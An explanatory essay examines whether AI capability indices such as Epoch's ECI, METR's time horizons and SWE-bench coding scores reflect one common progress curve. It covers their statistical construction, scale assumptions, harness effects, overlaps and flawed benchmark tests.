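# Do AI capability indices and software-engineering benchmarks show one common progress curve?

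## Which measures are compared, and what would a common progress curve be?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the same rule for each model. Scores on many benchmarks have climbed quickly in recent years. Because single benchmarks do not stay useful for long, researchers also built two other kinds of measure, and these have climbed quickly too. Capability indices combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and the time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Forecasters often treat all of these measures as reflecting a single trend. If they are right, changes in one measure roughly indicate changes in the others, and may also be a guide to abilities that nobody has tested directly.

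### The measures

When the best scores come close to a benchmark's ceiling, the benchmark no longer separates strong models from one another, which researchers call saturation. Testers then write a harder benchmark, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that this leaves no continuous set of scores for plotting a long-term trend.

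A capability index gives each model a single score, which a statistical procedure estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks of differing difficulty. Examples include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because it should reflect a broad ability that helps with many tasks, so a model that excels in one specialty may score low. Only models with results on at least four benchmarks receive an ECI score. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. The units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not necessarily 50% more capable than one that scores 100. However, Epoch says that in theory a 10-point gain is as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150.

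SWE-bench is a family of software-engineering benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The model receives the code of a real project and a report of a real problem with it, and must change the code to fix the problem. Automated tests check whether it succeeded. The score is the share of problems solved, so it cannot exceed 100%. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), they were selected to be well specified and checkable by a program.

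A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. A program that can grade a benchmark can also grade training attempts. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), by 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models this way to improve their reasoning, and the results were most striking where answers were easy to verify. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as an example.

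Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

To compute it, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, a person takes three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names. In another, a person takes about an hour to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that converts data between formats. One of the longest takes eight hours and involves making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR lacks reliable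 human times, it uses estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The part of the scale on which the newest models sit therefore rests largely on estimates of how long people would need.

Next the model attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 1 for very short tasks down to 0 for very long ones:

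p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fitting procedure finds h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8 (with natural logarithms) would have a 75% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of this size in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

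A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

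The estimate also needs tasks that the model fails, since without them the data don't constrain the upper end of the curve. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. An update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

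A model attempts software tasks inside a harness, which consists of the software that passes it instructions and carries out its commands, the tools it may use, and the limits on its attempts. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. When METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026, it re-ran five models on the old tasks and found that two did significantly better with the old software. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. METR judged this effect small compared with that of changing the tasks. It is also small relative to the growth of a measure that doubles every few months, but it could matter a good deal when comparing two models released weeks apart.

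Trend lines usually run only through frontier models, meaning those that set a new best score on the measure in question when they came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this convention as the default in both Epoch's and METR's earlier analyses. A model can be on the frontier of one measure and not another. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in METR's table of January 2026, at 320 minutes. But it scored 149.9 on the ECI in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released six days earlier and scored 154.0. The two trends therefore run through overlapping but different sets of models.

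### What it means for measures to agree

People who say these measures agree may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest form of a common progress curve is that the measures put models in the same order. This doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI measures, similarly, can show which of two models is ahead but not by how much.

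A stronger claim is that the measures move at the same pace. This is what a common progress curve means here, that different measures follow one underlying trend once their units are converted. Testing the claim requires a conversion rate between ECI points and hours. Epoch offered a rough one when it launched the ECI, when a gain of 5 points seemed to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. An analyst can then check whether the two trends have the same slope and whether they share a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted line changes slope. The levels need not match, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the time-horizon method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, found similar exponential trends there with very different absolute horizons.

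An invented example shows how much two measures can differ on the pace of progress even when they rank models in the same order. Four models are released at six-month intervals, and the fourth column converts their index scores into horizons, assuming that each 5-point gain doubles the horizon.

| Model | Months since model A | Capability index | Horizon implied by the index | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
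| A | 0 | 130 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| B | 6 | 135 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| C | 12 | 140 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| D | 18 | 145 | 2 hours | 8 hours |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, and the ordinary correlation between the index and the logarithm of the measured horizon is 0.99. But the index gains 5 points every six months, while the horizon doubles once in the first six months and twice in each six-month period after that, so only the horizon's trend has a breakpoint, at model B. Extrapolating the two trends to a year after model D gives very different results. The index trend reaches 155, which converts to a horizon of 8 hours, no more than model D already has. The horizon's own recent trend reaches 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

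The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon may not be constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and about 30 minutes, and rises close to linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If an ECI point is the same size everywhere on the scale, the number of points per doubling cannot be the same in both ranges. According to the figures in Lee's article, the best models crossed most of the easier range between GPT-4, in March 2023, and o1, in December 2024, so an apparent change of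 pace in those years needs particularly careful interpretation.

The third claim is that the measures move together because they have one cause. Equal pace does not establish this. One measure could rise because models reason better and another because engineers improved the harness, with the slopes matching by accident. There could also be a single cause narrower than general capability. If companies applied reinforcement learning mostly to coding and mathematics, SWE-bench scores would rise, and so would an index with many coding and mathematics benchmarks, while performance on work that is hard to check might barely move. A forecaster who extrapolates from these measures to other tasks therefore needs the claim about cause as well as the one about pace.

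### The argument from corroboration

The case for a common curve relies heavily on two accelerations in 2024. Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and called this "consistent with" a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. Commentators then used each result to check the other. METR's tasks are nearly all software and research engineering, but the ECI covers a wider range of tasks, so its acceleration suggests that the horizon did not speed up only because developers were concentrating on code.

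The strongest argument for a common curve starts from the fact that the two organisations build their measures differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI, which uses no human completion times and assumes nothing about how capability changes over time. METR times people on a suite of software tasks and fits each model's results against those times. A defect in one measure, such as an odd selection of benchmarks or a badly estimated task length, has no obvious way of bending the other measure's trend in the same year. Ho and colleagues also found that their index scores predicted METR's horizons fairly well. The arrival in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering, could have produced a real change. A single underlying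 quantity that began to grow faster would easily explain all of this.

Agreement between the two measures is evidence of a common acceleration only if their errors have separate sources. A shared error, meaning a cause other than capability that moves both measures in the same direction, would produce the same agreement without a common acceleration. The essay on the missing y-axis suggests one such cause. At about the time reasoning models appeared, both measures may have moved from older, easier tasks to newer ones that separate reasoning models more sharply, so steady progress could have looked like a speed-up on both. This objection applies to the pace of progress, which forecasts use, but not to the ranking of models.

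Forecasters have good reason to want the argument to succeed, because each measure lacks something that the other has. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one reader observed that the index draws on more, and more diverse, data than the time horizon, but that its axis means little to anyone who doesn't already know it. The time horizon is stated in hours of human work, which people already understand. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a judgement that Witkin quotes and disputes in *Against the METR graph*. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends the recent trend to systems that, by the end of 2027, can do a month of software work of the kind a newcomer to a project could do. With a sound conversion, a forecaster could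 use the index's broader data and state the result in hours, even for models too strong for METR's tasks. Forecasters already do this, but Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overstate the length of real research task that a model can handle.

The same inference now affects judgements about safety. In November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR published an assessment of how much the company's own models were speeding up its research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, part of the evidence was the slope of Anthropic's models on the ECI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate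 holds at least for tasks that are easy to measure. That qualification would make little difference if the measures followed a common curve with one general cause, but otherwise the pace on the index could double with a much smaller change in the research work that no program can grade.

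## How does a capability index turn many benchmarks into one number?

Averaging each model's benchmark scores would not produce a reliable capability index, because models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. A model from 2023 may have results only on benchmarks that current models have nearly mastered, and a new model only on hard ones, so the older model could have the higher average. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, addresses the same problem for students who sit exams of different difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. Ho and colleagues adapted this method to AI benchmarks, and the ECI uses their approach.

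### The model and the fit

The method rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is model m's predicted score on benchmark b, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for the time horizon. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The more a benchmark's problems vary in difficulty, the shallower its slope.

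METR's formula has almost the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. But Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' scores rather than from human time.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and their difficulties are 1 and 2. A model with a capability of 1.5 should score σ(1), or 73%, on the easier benchmark and σ(−1), or 27%, on the harder one. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% and 50%. This half-unit gain adds 15 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one. The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends, so a given gain in capability changes scores least when they are already close to 0% or 100%.

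In practice, researchers start with the scores and work backwards. Undoing σ turns the first model's 73% and 27% into 1 and −1, and the second model's 88% and 50% into 2 and 0. The second model is ahead by 1 on both benchmarks, so the benchmarks' slopes must be equal. Each model does better by 2 on the easier benchmark, twice the second model's lead, so the benchmarks must be twice as far apart in difficulty as the models are in capability.

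Once researchers know how much harder one benchmark is than the other, they can estimate the capability of a model tested on only one of them. A third model that scored 88% on the easier benchmark would have a capability of 2, the same as a fourth model that scored 50% on the harder one. The method can therefore compare models that have no test in common, provided that enough other models link the tests.

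The scores don't determine the scale's unit or zero point. Doubling every distance on the scale and halving the slopes gives the same predictions, as does moving every model and benchmark up or down by the same amount. Ho and colleagues fix the unit and zero point by convention, setting the slope of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

The dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about seven scores per model and about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It excluded systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many specialised harnesses for SWE-bench Verified.

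Real scores never match the equation exactly, so a program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores. It also applies a small penalty to large values, called regularisation, which discourages extreme estimates where there is little data. Fitting these values, about 250 in all, usually takes a few seconds at most.

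On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch stretches and shifts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One original unit therefore equals about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4 scores about 125.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, a wide range of difficulties fits the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

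### What the current version changes

Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, who leads work on the index, lists a report on the change dated 4 November 2026. The equation is the same, but the old fit gave one best value for each capability, difficulty and slope, and the new one gives a range of plausible values with a probability for each. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

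The Bayesian version also weights errors differently from least squares, which gives a ten-point miss the same weight wherever it occurs. It models scores as scattering less near 0% and 100%, and it estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. If a benchmark's scores typically differ from the predictions by 10 points in the middle of the curve, the typical difference is modeled as about 6 points where the predicted score is 90%. Other things equal, a noisy benchmark has less influence on a model's ECI than a precise one.

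The data have also grown. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, all released since 2023. Epoch's *Overview* still gives 41 benchmarks, but the longer list is more reliable because Epoch generates it from the settings used to run the index.

Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, which turns a raw 40% on a test with four options per question into 20%. Where a benchmark has a known share of faulty problems, Epoch treats the highest achievable score as 100%. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, such as at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch uses the highest. The index therefore describes models at their best settings, which may cost far more to run than the settings people normally use.

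In an example from Epoch's documentation, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have recently gained 14 points a year. At that pace, the increase would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI. AI progress could therefore look much faster to someone who watched only ARC-AGI than to someone who watched only WeirdML.

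### What the fit assumes and what it finds

The equation assigns each model a single capability number, so the fit will produce one whatever the scores look like. If half of all models were good at code and bad at images, and the other half were good at images and bad at code, the program would still rank them all on one scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. They chose one for simplicity, to see whether the results would be informative.

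The single number could have predicted benchmark scores badly, so how well it predicts them is an empirical finding. Ho and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These are good results for such a simple equation, but they probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because the same scores were used to estimate the capabilities and the averages leave out the benchmarks with the least data.

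The single number works less well for predicting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the main coding benchmarks, than on most others. The score predicted from it was too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, like other Claude models, tends to be stronger at coding than its general score suggests.

The number also depends on which benchmarks go into the fit and how testers divided them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty is essentially the same as doubling its weight. For example, if a model has taken four benchmarks and one of them tests coding, splitting that one raises coding from one score in four to two in five. This happens because the method uses one overall score per benchmark. Methods that work with individual questions would avoid the problem, but for many benchmarks nobody has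 published results at that level.

The current fit also uses whole-benchmark scores. Its list includes several pairs of related tests, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or the computer-use tests OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. That policy is sensible, but it leaves the balance between subjects partly to the people who write benchmarks. If they produced mostly coding tests for two years, the index would lean further towards coding without anyone at Epoch deciding that it should. Ho and colleagues thought their own set of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

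### Where the index overlaps with coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was one of the 38 benchmarks in the original ECI fit and is one of the 59 in the current fit. Models with a high ECI therefore tend to do well on SWE-bench Verified partly because those scores are used to calculate ECI.

A rough calculation shows how much one benchmark can change a model's index score. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of four benchmarks, all with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1 per ECI point. If it scored 70% on the coding benchmark instead, and the benchmark curves stayed fixed, the least-squares fit would raise its index score by about 2 points. With eight benchmarks, the rise would be about 1 point. At 14 points a year, 2 points is about seven weeks of progress. A single coding benchmark therefore cannot explain much of a multi-year trend, but it can easily change the order of two models released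 in the same month.

Besides SWE-bench Verified, the index currently includes other coding benchmarks, such as Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing, and GSO, which tests whether a model can make software run faster. Improvements that help on all of these would move the index considerably more than a gain on one benchmark could. SWE-bench Pro is not in the index, so comparing it with the ECI avoids direct overlap, but these other coding benchmarks still contribute to the index.

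Epoch also publishes a software-engineering version of the index, the SWE-ECI, but it cannot be used to check whether coding has kept pace with general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the SWE-ECI uses a subset of the benchmarks in the general index and takes their difficulties and slopes from the general fit. Only the models' capabilities are re-estimated, from their scores on the software benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least two of these to get a score. Epoch then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The software index must therefore rise 20 points between those two models, exactly as the general index does.

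The borrowed slopes have a similar effect on the rest of the scale. Suppose coding improves very quickly, and models go from 20% to 80% on a software benchmark while the general index gains only 13 points. The general fit will give that benchmark a steep slope of about 0.21, and converting the software scores with that slope produces a gain of 13 points on the software index. If coding had improved slowly, and the same rise had taken 35 points on the general index, the slope would be about 0.08 and the software index would gain 35 points. In both cases the software index gains as many points as the general index, because the slope used to convert its scores comes from the general fit.

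Epoch says in its documentation that the domain indices cannot show long-term trends in different fields and do not mean that mathematics and software have improved at the general rate. They can show that a model is stronger in one field than another. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. The domain indices can also show a one-off jump, or a developer's models going from weak to strong in a field relative to their general scores.

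Whether the ECI overlaps with METR's time horizon depends on the version. When Epoch launched the index, its staff said it did not use METR's benchmarks but might add them later. The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used also do not include METR's measure, so their comparison of index scores with time horizons was not directly circular.

Epoch AI now includes "METR Time Horizons" among the external leaderboards used to fit the ECI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that the values come directly from METR's analysis. Their influence on the index is hard to judge because ECI inputs must lie between 0 and 1, while a time horizon is a length of time with no upper limit, and the published list of adjustments does not include a way to convert one into the other. The horizon is only one of 59 inputs, and METR has measured far fewer than 264 models, so the effect on most scores is probably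 small. But any comparison between the two measures uses the models that METR has measured, so an analyst who correlates current ECI scores with time horizons should first remove the horizon from the index, or use a version from before Epoch added it.

### Whether a point means the same everywhere on the scale

Epoch AI's claim that the best ECI score has "advanced linearly" since September 2024 and the claim that progress sped up in April 2024 both depend on a point being the same amount of progress at 140 as at 160. The fit doesn't use release dates, so Epoch didn't build in the straight line. But the essay on the missing y-axis argues that the equation determines the size of the intervals, and that the benchmark scores alone do not establish it.

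On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats the steps from 27% to 50%, 50% to 73%, 73% to 88% and 88% to 95% as equal gains of one unit. This equality follows from the choice of σ, not from evidence that each step takes the same additional capability. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently.

An invented example shows how the choice of scale affects trends. The best model gains 10 points a year on an index like the ECI. Scale A stretches the upper part of the index with the formula 130 + (index − 130)² / 20, and Scale B compresses it with 130 + √(20 · (index − 130)). Both leave 130 and 150 unchanged. The last column gives the best model's expected score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 on the original index.

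| Year | Original index | Scale A | Scale B | Expected benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 12% |
| 1 | 140 | 135 | 144.1 | 27% |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 3 | 160 | 175 | 154.5 | 73% |

Progress is steady on the original index, accelerates on scale A (with yearly gains of 5, 15 and 25 points) and slows on scale B. The models are in the same order on all three, and adjusting the benchmark's curve to match each scale leaves the expected scores unchanged, so no results on this benchmark could show which scale is correct.

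The ECI avoids this ambiguity by requiring every benchmark to follow a logistic curve, which the fit can shift or stretch but not otherwise change. On scales A and B, benchmarks of different difficulty would need curves of different shapes. Simplicity is a reasonable argument for the original scale, since one curve shape describes dozens of benchmarks fairly well. But real benchmarks follow the logistic curve only approximately, and it isn't clear why equal steps on the original scale should be equal steps in capability.

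According to the essay, a different curve would probably change the details of the ECI more than its broad shape, and the benchmarks are a greater concern. Testers design new benchmarks to separate current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. The fit can give steeper slopes to newer benchmarks that separate models more sharply, but this correction relies on the assumption that all the curves have the same shape.

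Educational researchers face this problem in vertical scaling, which combines tests for different age groups into one scale. Depending on the method, children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down with age, and there is little evidence to show which result is right. Epoch has far less data than those researchers, who may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

The objection also applies to the time horizon, because an extra hour of horizon need not represent a fixed amount of capability. METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI research put together. Few people would accept this, so the horizon is usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. Each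 doubling also corresponds to roughly six more percentage points of METR's tasks completed, so the same test results look exponential when measured in hours and close to linear when measured by the share of tasks completed.

Epoch answers that absolute slopes on the ECI mean nothing, but that relative changes in slope do show faster or slower progress. It also accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Relative changes are unaffected when the whole scale changes by a constant factor. If Epoch moved its anchors and made every point half as large, the slopes before and after a breakpoint would both double, and their ratio would stay the same. But stretching the scale unevenly can change the ratio. On scale A the slope triples between the first year and the second, although nothing about the models has changed. The near doubling of the ECI's pace in 2024 is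 therefore a result on the logistic scale, and it is evidence about capability only to the extent that one trusts that scale.

Some claims about pace hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Suppose one group of models took two years to go from 135 to 145 and another took one year. The second group was faster on the original index, scale A and scale B, because both groups covered the same range. Epoch AI also reports a pace of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for reasoning models at the frontier. An analyst could compare the two groups' pace over any range both crossed without assuming that every point represents the same amount of progress. The 2024 acceleration is harder to defend this way, because the frontier crosses each part of the scale only once, so its earlier and later pace can't be compared over the same range.

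## What does a rising SWE-bench score show?

A SWE-bench score is easier to interpret than an ECI score because it counts software repairs. Each problem is based on an issue, a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, and on the change that the project's maintainers accepted in response.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows one such problem, from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A user had pointed out that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The pattern Django used to check usernames ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the position just before a final line break. The maintainers fixed this by changing two lines, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text.

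A model attempts this problem without access to the fix or the tests. The grader then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so here they must check that Django rejects a username that ends with a line break. Tests in the second set passed before and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. A score of 60% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified therefore means that 300 patches passed all their tests. The score doesn't measure whether the code is readable or whether a maintainer would want it.

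### Three versions

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the original benchmark, which has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Some were impossible to solve from the description alone, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the 2,294 problems, with three engineers per problem. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task comes with a written specification, and the solutions often span several files (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). Pro is harder than Verified. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and 69.2%. A chart that switched from Verified to Pro would show a drop of 15 to 19 points for these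 models even though the models hadn't changed.

Most problems in Verified are small. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a study for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that 87% of the problems are bug fixes and that annotators estimated an engineer who knew the code could solve about 90% of the problems in less than an hour each. These estimates may be too low. When METR timed engineers on four of the problems estimated to take under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

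Half of the problems date from 2020 or earlier. Nearly half come from Django, and over 80% come from just five projects. The code is all public and popular, so it was probably in models' training data. Brand and Denain concluded that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by itself, but that this would be hard to generalise to the private code most engineers work on.

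### The scores so far

The last three scores below come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI, a company that tests models, produced all three using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line.

| Model | Date | Version | Harness | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | October 2023 | Original | File search, no tools | 1.96% | −3.91 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Verified | Agentless | 33.2% | −0.70 |
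| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% | 3.48 |

Both the problems and the harness changed between Claude 2 and GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the 31-point rise came from better models. The harness alone can change scores a lot. With a different harness, SWE-Agent, GPT-4o scored only 23% on Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch's February 2026 harness upgrade raised scores so much that its default chart now leaves out earlier results.

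OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. The choice of harness affects scores here too. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran OpenAI's models in a plain command-line harness and in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Codex added about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 difference is nearly half as large as the eight-month rise.

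The newest models may depend less on the harness. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each on a repaired version of Pro. The gap between best and worst scores was less than 2 points for two of the models and 7.5 points for the third. But the two models with the smaller gaps scored above 95%, which left little room for a difference between harnesses to show.

The same compression near 0% and 100% distorts trends measured in percentage points. One remedy is to convert scores with the logit, which undoes the function σ used in the ECI and the time horizon:

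logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the odds of success. At 69.0%, GPT-5 solves about 2.2 problems for every one it fails, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.80.

GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were released about six months apart. The score rose from 69.0% with GPT-5 to 78.2% with Opus 4.6, a gain of 9.2 points or 0.48 logits. It then rose to 97.0% with Opus 5, a gain of 18.8 points or 2.20 logits. Progress in the second half-year was about twice as fast in percentage points and more than four times as fast in logits. The logit comparison is the better guide if scores rise with capability along a logistic curve, as the ECI assumes.

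However, the logit magnifies errors near the ceiling. Opus 5 failed 15 problems out of 500. Five more failures would lower its logit by 0.30, but would lower the logit of a model at 80% by only 0.06. The apparent acceleration in 2026 therefore depends heavily on a few dozen problems that earlier models failed.

Not all of those problems were large. Vals AI also breaks down its results by the annotators' time estimates. The table omits three problems with estimates above four hours.

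| Estimated human time | Share of problems | Average lines changed | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 | 65% | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 | 26% | 43% | 90% |

The steepest gains were on the longest problems, but there are only 42 of them. About 22 of the 28 points between GPT-5 and Opus 5 came from problems estimated to take under an hour.

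### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of these 138 problems had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

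The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function a different name. Other tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library sympy fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three even though the problem description covers only one.

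The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, or 16% of Verified, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited ones. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. They checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve and found 14 of those 40 invalid.

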